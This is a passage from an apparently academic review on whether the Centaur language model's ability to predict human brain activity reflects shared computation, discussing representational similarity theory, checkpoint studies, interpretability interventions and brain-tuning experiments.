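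Another condition used random labels, which barely changed how well the answers separated the texts but reorganised the hidden states at the answer position. A probe moved between the base and fine-tuned models lost 0.86 on newspaper segments, compared with 0.22 after training on the conversations alone and 2.09 after training on correct labels. These hidden states can therefore change considerably even when the model learns nothing valid about the task. This strengthens the case for comparing Centaur's brain scores with those of a copy of Llama trained on random choices.

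### What the hidden states contain about individuals

Asano and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training on human choices. They started from Qwen3-8B, trained it on Psych-101 to make a Centaur-style model, and then trained that model further to predict what a person does in one task from their choices in another. They called the result Cross-Centaur.

They then trained probes to classify people as above or below the median on a behavioural measure, such as risk preference in a card game or regret in a bandit game (how far rewards fell short of the best available). The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could detect information that a weighted sum would miss. Their input was the final layer's hidden states, averaged over the whole prompt. The prompt did not include the choices to be predicted. The table gives average accuracy across the four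 task categories, where chance is about 0.50.

| Model | Choices from the same task | Choices from a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Centaur-style model | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Cross-Centaur | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Training on Psych-101 hardly affected what the probes could recover. On bandit games, where training had clearly improved the predictions of people's choices, probe accuracy rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. One would expect this if the model had mostly learned to make better use of information about people that it already contained.

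The probes may also have been too coarse to detect a change. In six of the twelve comparisons behind the table, the untuned model and the Centaur-style model had identical accuracy to three decimals. Averaging over the prompt could hide changes at a few important positions. A probe for a person's general tendency also might not detect changes in how the model tracks rewards from round to round. The experiment also used a much smaller model than Centaur.

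Cross-Centaur's advantage is in carrying information from one task to another, as its training would suggest. Accuracy rose most, from 0.54 to 0.75, on risk and delay tasks when the earlier choices came from another task in that category. It fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55, on social tasks paired with a task from another category.

A plot of Cross-Centaur's hidden states suggests where this information appears. After a transcript of bandit choices, the states only weakly ordered people by risk preference in the card game. The ordering became clearer when Asano and colleagues appended a description of the card game. A transformer of this kind can't revise its states at earlier positions when more text follows, so the change must come from the positions of the description. Similarly, in the authorship result, the positions after a text determined how the model used it. The plot is weaker evidence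 than the probe accuracies, however, because only about a hundred people did both kinds of task. A linear probe on thousands of dimensions can order that many people almost perfectly by chance, so researchers need to test it on people it hasn't seen.

### Larger changes and brain alignment

A test with specialised models gives little support for the idea that larger changes from fine-tuning bring larger gains in brain prediction, as one might expect if fine-tuning worked by making representations more brain-like. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made "experts" in six domains (sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract). From each of three base models, they made one set of experts by fine-tuning on text from each domain and another by only adding an instruction to the prompt. They compared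 the results with brain scans of 62 people listening to stories or reading.

For each domain they took the brain regions that earlier studies associate with it, and ranked the six experts by how well each predicted activity inside those regions relative to outside. Their main measure is

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching expert

The average rank expected by chance is 3.5, so a positive value means that experts tend to do best in the regions for their own domain. The value for one set of prompted experts was 1.56, or an average rank of just under 2. It was positive in all eighteen combinations of base model, method and dataset, and significant in twelve. These ranks reflect tiny differences in predictive accuracy. Correlations for the matching expert were usually less than 0.004 higher than for the others.

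Fine-tuning pushed the experts' representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, as measured by CKA, but didn't consistently align them better with the brain. Fine-tuned sets whose predicted brain maps differed more from expert to expert tended to have lower displacement (r = −0.55). Models fine-tuned on superficial styles such as pirate English differed from one another nearly four times as much as the domain experts did, but didn't match the brain regions as well. The size of a change in representation therefore doesn't show whether the change makes a model more like the brain.

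Because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, Sourati and colleagues infer that specialisation amplifies structure the model already has. The equivalent test for Centaur would add other participants' transcripts to Llama's prompt, before the one it processes. If this raised Llama's brain-prediction score as much as fine-tuning did, Centaur's higher score wouldn't require representations that Llama can't form.

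Specialisation also left whole-brain accuracy almost unchanged. In the largest dataset, accuracy rose by 0.1% for prompted Llama experts and 1.0% for fine-tuned ones, and neither change was significant. Centaur's score in the two-step task, however, rose on average across brain regions. The people scanned during that task were playing a game close to one in Centaur's training data, whereas the stories used to test the experts had no particular connection to their training texts.

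### Alignment over the course of training

Centaur's before-and-after comparison can't show whether the brain score rose along with the behavioural fit. Studies that test models at many checkpoints suggest the two don't necessarily rise together.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) scored 34 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, in eight sizes. Each model was trained from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. They used regression to predict recordings from the brain's language network in five datasets, testing on stories or topics left out when fitting the regression. They also measured behavioural alignment, the correlation between how badly a model predicts each word and how long people take to read it.

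The brain score stayed near that of the untrained model until about 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at around 2 to 8 billion tokens and levelled off or declined. The peak came within about the first 3% of training, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed it. The score followed the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving long afterwards. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 and linked the same kind of grammatical knowledge to the emergence of a difference between the brain's hemispheres in how well the model predicts their activity.

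Brain and behavioural alignment rose together only up to about 2 billion training tokens. The correlation between them then faded, and in the larger models it became negative. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the models had become better than people at predicting words and had started to use regularities that people don't.

Instruction tuning is closer than pretraining to what happened to Centaur, which started from a fully trained model. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 instruction-tuned models with the 8 models they came from. Tuning raised the brain score by 6.2% on average, a relative gain that is small in absolute terms. For one model with 13 billion parameters, the correlation went from 0.220 to 0.229. Tuning generally did not improve the match with reading times, which was unchanged or worse for half the models.

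The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured its brain score at regular intervals. The score rose as training progressed. A second copy, trained on the same data without the instructions, also improved, but less. Part of the gain therefore came from the added text alone, and the same might be true of Centaur.

Later results on instruction tuning conflict. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which instruction-tuned Llama models predicted brain activity during reading no better than their base models. Sourati and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole brain may have hidden changes in particular regions. Behaviour and brain scores are still related, though. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models made less brain-aligned also did worse on linguistic tasks.

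### A checkpoint study for Centaur

To test the claim for Centaur, researchers would repeat its fine-tuning and save copies along the way. Each copy would need to store only the adapters. Most copies should come from early in training, when change is likely to be fastest. For each copy, researchers would measure the NLL on new participants and the brain-prediction score on the two-step scans, with separate scores for choices and feedback. They would also apply probes for treasure, rare flights and alien values, including probes trained on Llama.

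A high correlation between the two curves wouldn't be enough, because any two measures that improve during training will correlate, as the invented numbers below show.

| Share of training completed | NLL | Brain-prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.330 |
| 3% | 0.52 | 0.345 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.350 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.350 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.350 |

The brain score stops rising after a tenth of the training, while the fit to behaviour continues to improve. The correlation of −0.86 is therefore weaker support than it seems for the claim that better prediction of people brings better prediction of the brain. Early familiarity with the transcript format would explain this plateau better than learning about human choices would.

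Matching checkpoints from the copy trained on random choices would help separate these explanations by showing how much of the early rise occurs without human choices to learn from. The probes would also show whether alien values became easier to decode at the same time, or whether a probe trained on Llama could already decode them before fine-tuning.

The study would need several training runs, because the differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be very small. A smaller base model would make repeated runs practical, but researchers would first need to confirm that fine-tuning it produces a clear gain on the same scans.

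## Whether similar representations imply the same computation

Even if researchers ran the missing controls and found that Centaur and people arrange the situations of the two-step task alike, the two might still use that arrangement differently. Two systems can share a representation but differ in the later steps, and they can also give the same answers from very different representations.

### An example with two layers

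Both cases already occur in a linear network with two layers, which computes

h = W₁x and y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, h the hidden representation and y the output. If the columns of X are the inputs, the dot products between their hidden representations form the similarity matrix

S = (W₁X)ᵀ(W₁X) = XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X

Now take any invertible matrix Q. Multiply the first layer by Q and the second by its inverse:

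y = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

S′ = XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

The two new factors cancel in the output, so the network computes the same function, but the similarity matrix generally changes unless Q only rotates or reflects the hidden representations. Changing W₂ alone changes the function but not the similarity matrix, because W₂ doesn't appear in that matrix.

The planner from the two-step task fits this form. Let x = (m, s) hold the value of the best alien on planet M and on planet S. The second layer holds the flight probabilities, with ship V in the first row and ship F in the second. With a semicolon between rows, the planner's layers are

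W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], W₂ = [0.3 0.7; 0.7 0.3]

Choosing Q = [1 1; 0 1] gives a recoded planner, whose hidden units hold m + s and s instead of m and s:

QW₁ = [1 1; 0 1], W₂Q⁻¹ = [0.3 0.4; 0.7 −0.4]

A mistaken planner keeps the original first layer but has W₂ = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7], as if each ship usually flew to the other planet. The table compares the three networks when only planet M is worth visiting, x = (1, 0), and when only planet S is, x = (0, 1).

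| Network | Hidden state, only M good | Hidden state, only S good | Dot product | Values of V and F, only M good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Recoded planner | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Mistaken planner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The planner and the recoded planner always choose the same ship to board, although their similarity matrices differ. The planner and the mistaken planner have identical hidden states and so would score perfectly on any measure of similarity, but they favour opposite ships.

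### When the task determines the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of layers that gives such a network the lowest possible error on a task. They distinguish four types of solution.

| Type of solution | What it keeps as small as possible, besides the error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
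| Least-squares | The overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden representations and second-layer weights | The training data determine it |
| Minimum weight norm | Weights in both layers | The training data determine it |

Braun and colleagues distinguish task-agnostic representations, which are almost arbitrary, from task-specific ones. In one demonstration, a network had to place items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. When the representations are task-specific, their similarity matrix reflects the hierarchy.

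They then let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and compared them using neuroscientists' methods. One method used regression to predict one network's hidden representations from another's. Its accuracy depended mainly on the types of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the networks was task-agnostic. Scores between the two task-specific types were stable, but they were below perfect even when the networks computed the same function.

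So why would a network ever settle on a task-specific representation? Good performance on new data doesn't require one. Neither does robustness to noise in the input, which raises the expected error by an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². That amount depends only on the product of the layers, where Q cancels. Noise in the weights themselves is different. With suitably scaled noise and P training examples, the expected error is

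(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

where c doesn't depend on the noise. Errors in the second layer multiply the hidden representation, and errors in the first layer pass through the second, so the size of both matters, and Q changes both. Braun and colleagues prove that only solutions with the minimum representation norm minimise this error. A linear network that is as robust as possible to parameter noise must therefore use a task-specific representation.

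In the two situations above, the sum ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 2 + 1.16 = 3.16 for the planner and 3 + 0.90 = 3.90 for the recoded planner, which noise in the weights would therefore disturb more. The lowest possible sum for this function is 2.80, and every network that reaches it has the same similarity matrix:

S = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7]

These numbers come from the flight probabilities. Two planners that learned the game separately and became as robust as possible would have to arrange the two situations in the same way.

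A high similarity score is about as likely when networks compute different functions as when they compute the same one if they are free to use any representation, but it is more likely with a shared function if the networks are robust. Among robust networks, similarity is therefore evidence of a shared function. If the probability of a high score were 0.8 with a shared function and 0.4 without, observing one would raise the probability of a shared function from 50% to 67%.

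Even then, the evidence is fallible. The most robust version of the mistaken planner has the same similarity matrix as the most robust planner, because swapping the two outputs does not change S. In general, when two solutions with the minimum representation norm have equal similarity matrices, their outputs on the training data can still differ by a rotation or reflection.

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. In another test, they rescaled, duplicated or added hidden units in ways that kept the function exactly the same. Noise in the weights then harmed the altered networks more than the originals.

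It is unclear how closely brains and language models meet the robustness condition. Synapses fluctuate in strength, so brains face noise of roughly this kind. Llama still works when its weights are rounded to four bits, which suggests some robustness, though rounding isn't random noise. Neither fact shows that either system is near the minimum. Braun and colleagues describe the preference for robust solutions as "an inductive bias rather than a general principle".

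Details of training can create such a preference. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model from small random batches of data, and approximates its randomness by a penalty on large gradients. Under this penalty, deep linear networks of different widths and depths all learn the same representation up to rotation and scale, although almost all solutions that minimize the error without the penalty lack this property. The proof requires the networks to learn the same targets from invertible transformations of the same inputs, and it fails if the remaining errors depend on the input.

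More data alone doesn't create the preference. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear networks to reconstruct their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs met the researchers' CKA criterion at any finite sample size. With the penalty, pairs met it reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

### What could be read out and what is read out

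A theorem from 2026 seems to contradict all this. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X similar if neither contains information about X that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

I stands for conditional mutual information, the information that two variables share once a third is known. Functional similarity is the same condition with a task Y in place of X. If the input determines the right answer to the task, two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer.

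The apparent conflict comes from the word "functional". The definition assumes a perfect readout that extracts everything a representation contains about the task. By this standard the planner and the mistaken planner are functionally similar, because either hidden state would support correct ship values with the right second layer. Braun and colleagues instead compare what networks compute with their actual second layers. The theorem covers only what could be read out of a representation, and the linear example shows that this does not determine what a network actually reads out.

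The theorem also holds for readouts of limited power, such as linear ones, under certain conditions. To test it, Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models. They trained a connecting layer to pass one model's representation to another's readout, and counted the two as functionally similar if the combined model kept more than 95% of the second model's accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the share of pairs that were functionally similar approached 100%. Many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar, since a task may need only a small part of what a representation contains. The tests covered only models of the same general architecture and included no transformers.

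Centaur's brain result is far from meeting the theorem's premise, which requires each representation to reconstruct the other without loss. Almudévar and Ortega score a pair of representations by the worse of the two directions. Centaur's hidden states predict about 14% of the variance in the brain signal, and the original analysis didn't attempt the reverse prediction. Even perfect reconstruction in both directions would show only that a suitable readout could get the same answers from Centaur's hidden states as from the brain signal.

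### Different algorithms on the same representation

Systems can also share a representation and give the same answers but compute them by different steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Their task used 59 numbers instead of 12, and networks with two different architectures learned to place the numbers on circles.

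One architecture used the "clock" algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. The other used the "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds the slice of the disc that contains it. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the scores that the two algorithms give are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Both scores are normally highest for the right answer. The additional factor in the pizza algorithm shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, so the algorithm can't tell these sums apart, and a network needs several circles to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second architecture, the pizza formula accounted for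 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. Comparing only how the two networks arrange the numbers would have missed this difference.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a later study, disputes how deeply the two kinds of network differ. It reports that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out one. On this account, the networks share an abstract algorithm but differ in its details.

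Whether two systems perform "the same computation" depends on the level of description. A planner that weights the aliens' values by flight probabilities and a network with a stored rule for switching ships could both be described as "choosing the ship that leads to treasure". Cognitive alignment requires a shared mechanism, with the same variables and operations, so agreement at that abstract level is not enough.

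In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to detect shared algorithms from representations without first working out what the algorithms are. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal description of how a model solves a task, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its answers, then check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if there is no consistent difference.

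They tested this on six handwritten algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. In a task about completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. This matched differences that other researchers had found by examining the models' internal workings.

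Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be, given a distance d_repr between the models' representations:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Each κ measures how much implementations of one interpretation can differ. The δ terms measure the error in linearly predicting the model's output from its layers' representations and vice versa, and Δ bounds the difference between the two models' outputs. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a model from its representations, and L limits how much a small change in those parts can alter the representations.

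Suppose ω is 0, the δ terms and Δ add up to 0.1, and L is 1. If d_repr is 0.9, the interpretations must differ by at least 0.4. If d_repr is 0 and each κ is 0.3, they may still differ by up to 0.7. A large difference in representation can therefore rule out a shared interpretation, but a perfect match confirms one only if each interpretation leaves little room for different implementations.

The assumptions behind the bounds would be hard to check for Centaur and a brain. The bounds assume that small changes in a model's parts have limited effects on its representations, and that the parts that matter can be identified from those representations. An fMRI signal averaged over a region is unlikely to be detailed enough to identify them. The upper bound also requires that the first system's architecture could implement the second system's interpretation. The practical test needs variants of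 both systems, which researchers can make for a language model but not for a person.

### Simple features dominate representations

Learning can make systems with different computations look alike. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the answer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

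The researchers trace this to two main causes. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other is that nonlinear features, such as "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), can be computed in several ways that no linear transformation can convert into one another.

The difference between habit and planning in the two-step task has this form. A planner tends to change ships after treasure on a rare flight or no treasure on a common one, that is, when exactly one of "treasure" and "common flight" is true. A habit-like learner needs to know only whether there was treasure. Let r and t again record treasure and a rare flight, each as +1 or −1. Suppose one model has hidden units r and t, and another has r, t and 0.32rt. The third unit carries the planning signal and accounts for about 5% of the second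 model's variance, much like the hard feature in the experiment. Across the four possible outcomes, the RSA and CKA scores between the two models both round to 1.00, although only the second model contains the signal that separates planning from habit.

Similar computations can also have different representations. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data, as an extreme case. Each step corresponds to a step of the ordinary calculation, but without the key, the intermediate results look nothing like the ordinary ones. They note that calculating this way is usually too slow to be practical, which may be one reason brains and networks tend to use simpler formats. They also argue that a strongly represented feature can help cause behaviour, so analysing representations can still identify some of what a system does.

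### Convergence without shared mechanisms

Capable models may also come to resemble each other, and people, because they all learn about the same world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that models trained on different data, even images and text, converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. Its main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. The researchers compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and the overlap was larger for better language models.

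Critics have since narrowed the claim. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of 0.135 in the original collection, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. It fell to 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million items. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Overlap also increased with better language models, but this increase levelled off in recent ones.

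In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models' similarity scores are inflated because these models have more dimensions and more layers to choose from. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly matched images and captions. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

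In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes both the scale and the kind of agreement at once. They find that models increasingly agree on which items are connected, both locally and in a tree of shortest links that spans the whole collection, but agree much less on distances. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the shared links in such trees simply join nearest neighbours. They also show that correcting the best score over all layers can by itself reverse a trend, from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of models. They consider global convergence an open question.

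*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that, without a criterion for what gives a representation its content, anyone relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation.

None of these critics denies that very different models share some structure. This shared structure is enough to explain part of the similarity between people and language models without any shared mechanism. A vision model and a language model can both place dogs near wolves even though one processes pixels and the other words. Likewise, separating wins from losses and one planet from the other is useful for any system that follows the two-step task, however it then uses those distinctions. Similarities of this kind could account for much of Llama's brain-prediction score.

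Convergence explains Centaur's lead over Llama less easily. López-Cardona and colleagues argue that if models and brains approach a common representation, the factors that drive convergence, such as scale and competence, should also improve alignment with the brain. But Centaur has nearly the same number of parameters as Llama and its additional training was narrow, so a general gain in capability probably doesn't explain the lead. A local form of convergence is more plausible, because learning to predict any sensible player requires tracking flights and rewards, and that alone might bring a model closer to the brain.

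Researchers could test this by fine-tuning Llama on the same games with choices from an artificial player that earns good rewards but decides differently from people. If Llama's predictions of brain activity improved as much as Centaur's did, the structure of the games would be enough to explain the gain. If they improved less, learning the human choices would have contributed something more, but that could still be which events people respond to rather than how they compute their response.

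## Experiments that intervene on the representations

Comparing copies of Llama trained on different players' choices would help show what fine-tuning adds to the match with the brain. To find out how a model computes its answers, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe the effect on those answers.

An intervention can show whether a model uses a variable that researchers can decode from it, which a correlation can't. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment in which they add one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no connection to anything later in the network. A probe would decode gender from this neuron perfectly, but changing the neuron's value would never change the model's answer.

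Researchers can remove a variable from a model's hidden states to test whether the model's answers depend on it, or set it to a different value to test whether the answers change as a theory predicts. Both methods can mislead. After a removal, other parts of the network sometimes compensate, so the variable may seem less important than it is. A large change can also produce hidden states that never occur in normal use, and the answers are then weak evidence of how the model usually works.

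### Prediction errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) ran the intervention experiments closest to Centaur, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. The team included Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's developers. The researchers studied whether Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of Centaur's base model, learns from rewards by temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method that neuroscientists have linked to dopamine signals in several species. They did not train the model on human choices.

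A TD learner stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After acting, it computes a prediction error δ and moves the value by a fraction α of that error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + αδ

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the spaceship example, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, treasure raises alien G's value from 0.5 to 0.75. The next time ship V lands on planet M, the landing itself produces an error of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and ship V's value rises from 0.5 to 0.625. This learner is still habit-like because it never uses the flight probabilities.

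Demircan and colleagues removed chance from their version of the two-step task. Going left always led to one place and going right to another, one marked by an apple and the other by an orange. Each second choice then earned a fixed number of points. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each, and often found the best route. A TD learner described its choices better than a learner that counted only immediate rewards (a total NLL of 2,729, against 2,864), and far better than a model that repeated earlier choices (5,745).

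To look for prediction errors inside Llama, the team used sparse autoencoders. A single variable may involve many of the 8,192 numbers in a hidden state, and each number may contribute to several variables. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state h from a list of features z, most of which are zero at any moment:

z = max(0, f(h)), h̃ = g(z)

loss = ‖h − h̃‖² + β‖z‖₁²

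The functions f and g are single layers, and h̃ is the rebuilt hidden state. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises activity in the features, with a strength set by β. The aim is for each feature to correspond to one understandable variable. The team trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers and correlated the features with the prediction errors of the TD learner.

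The feature that best matched the TD learner's prediction error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the destinations partway through a game. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and its choices became less like the TD learner's. Disabling the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the error did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's. Multiplying the prediction-error feature by −10 weakened the match between Llama's other features and the learner's values and errors.

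In a second task, Llama had to predict another player's moves, which is closer to what Centaur does. The players were 50 temporal-difference (TD) learners navigating a grid of 25 squares. Llama predicted their moves less well when Demircan and colleagues replaced the rewards in the transcript with random ones, so it didn't rely on the sequence of moves alone. Disabling four features that correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or more made its predictions significantly worse, while disabling control features in the same layers barely changed them.

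Llama might instead have looked up which move had worked best in the same square before. The team tested this on a larger grid with random starting points, where Llama still learned to predict the moves but such a look-up model stayed near chance.

The third task had no rewards. Llama processed a list of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 words, each with four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only 25% of the time. Llama was right 24.3% of the time. Disabling one prediction-error feature in layer 64 lowered this to 18.9%, removing about 31% of its advantage over random guessing among the 15 words. The same task also provides a realistic version of the unused neuron. From about layer 20, a probe could decode whether a word connected two clusters of the network, but this doesn't establish that Llama uses that information, because predicting the next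 word doesn't require it.

The correlations probably look somewhat stronger than they are, since the team picked the best match from thousands of features. The interventions are less affected by this, though the control features are a weak comparison. A feature unrelated to prediction errors may also be rarely active, and disabling it would then change nothing. A stricter control would disable features that are just as active but track something else, such as the number of points in the last round.

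The experiments still give good evidence that Llama uses signals resembling prediction errors before any training on human choices. Most of the analyses gave similar results in two other large models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, although neither played the two-step task as well. If Centaur's base model has such signals too, fine-tuning could have raised Centaur's score in the accumbens by making an existing signal more prominent rather than by creating a new one.

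None of these experiments tested Centaur itself. The two-step task left out the rare transitions needed to separate habit from planning, and Llama either made its own choices or predicted an algorithm's, never a person's. The experiments also don't show which steps inside Llama produce the prediction-error signal.

### Changing a model's match with the brain

Another group of experiments changes how well a model predicts brain activity. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models as they treat mice or fruit flies. Nobody designed these models' mechanisms to test a theory of the brain, so researchers first have to discover the mechanisms and then perturb them to find out which ones matter.

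Toneva gives an example of a brain score with a trivial cause. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex while people listen to speech. Longer written words tend to contain more speech sounds, and when Toneva's team removed information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict this activity. Her view partly answers Guest's complaint that nobody used a theory of cognition to build Centaur. A model built without a theory can still be useful for experiments, but its brain score alone doesn't explain anything.

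*When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, by Gabriele Merlin and Toneva, reports what happens when researchers deliberately make models worse at predicting the brain. The models were BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Merlin and Toneva fine-tuned each on stories that people had read in a scanner, with two objectives:

total loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

The language loss kept the model good at predicting words. For the brain loss, the researchers added an output that learned to predict the brain scans, but reversed its training signal before it reached the rest of the model. The rest of the model therefore learned to make the scans harder to predict. A control model went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

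They then compared the two models on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other linguistic knowledge. They used only pairs in which the first model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control but both predicted words about equally well. Averaged over models and datasets, the control model did better significantly more often. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, just short of significance for GPT-2 on one dataset (p = 0.055) and inconsistent for GPT-2 on the other, where the procedure had reduced the match with the brain less.

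Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is important for linguistic competence. A simpler interpretation is that people's brains respond to grammar and meaning, so a model that loses whatever predicts brain activity loses information about both. The tests make this interpretation more likely because they used probes, which measured what researchers could decode from the models rather than how well the models used language. The shuffled control accounts for the procedure but not for the amount of linguistic information removed. A better control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information without using brain data.

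The opposite intervention is brain-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune a model to predict brain scans. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) brain-tuned two speech models of 90 million parameters, using adapters of rank 8, the same rank as Centaur's. They trained the models on scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories, and tested them on a story left out of training and on scans of other people.

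Brain-tuning raised alignment in language regions by up to 50% in relative terms, which would take a score of 0.40 to 0.60. The brain-tuned models also needed about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original models' best score. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as a model tuned on three. The gains extended to a different story heard by 16 other people. When the models were instead trained further on the same audio without the scans, adding data did not produce the same steady improvement, so exposure to the stories can't explain it.

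The brain-tuned models also improved on two tests of speech sounds, but a comparison model tuned to match the hidden states of a language model did at least as well, so the improvement doesn't require brain data. The experiment shows that a small adapter can greatly increase a model's match with the brain when trained to do so, whereas Centaur's match was a by-product of training on choices. A useful reverse experiment would be to brain-tune Llama on the two-step scans, leaving out motor regions, and check whether it then predicts people's choices better.

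A third study, *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026), used brain scans to change a model's answers directly. The scans came from ten people solving 70 logic problems, some about categories ("All blons are pink") and others about order ("Ned is slower than Max"). Hidden states from ten language models predicted about 76% of the explainable variance in the brain's reasoning regions across all problems, but only about 27% within each type. Much of the high score therefore came from differences between the two types, just as Centaur's might come partly from differences between choices and feedback.

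To steer a model, Xiao and colleagues fitted a regression from its hidden state h to the scans, with weights W. They then computed how to change h so that the predicted activity Wh would become more similar to the recorded activity:

direction = Wᵀ ∂S/∂(Wh)

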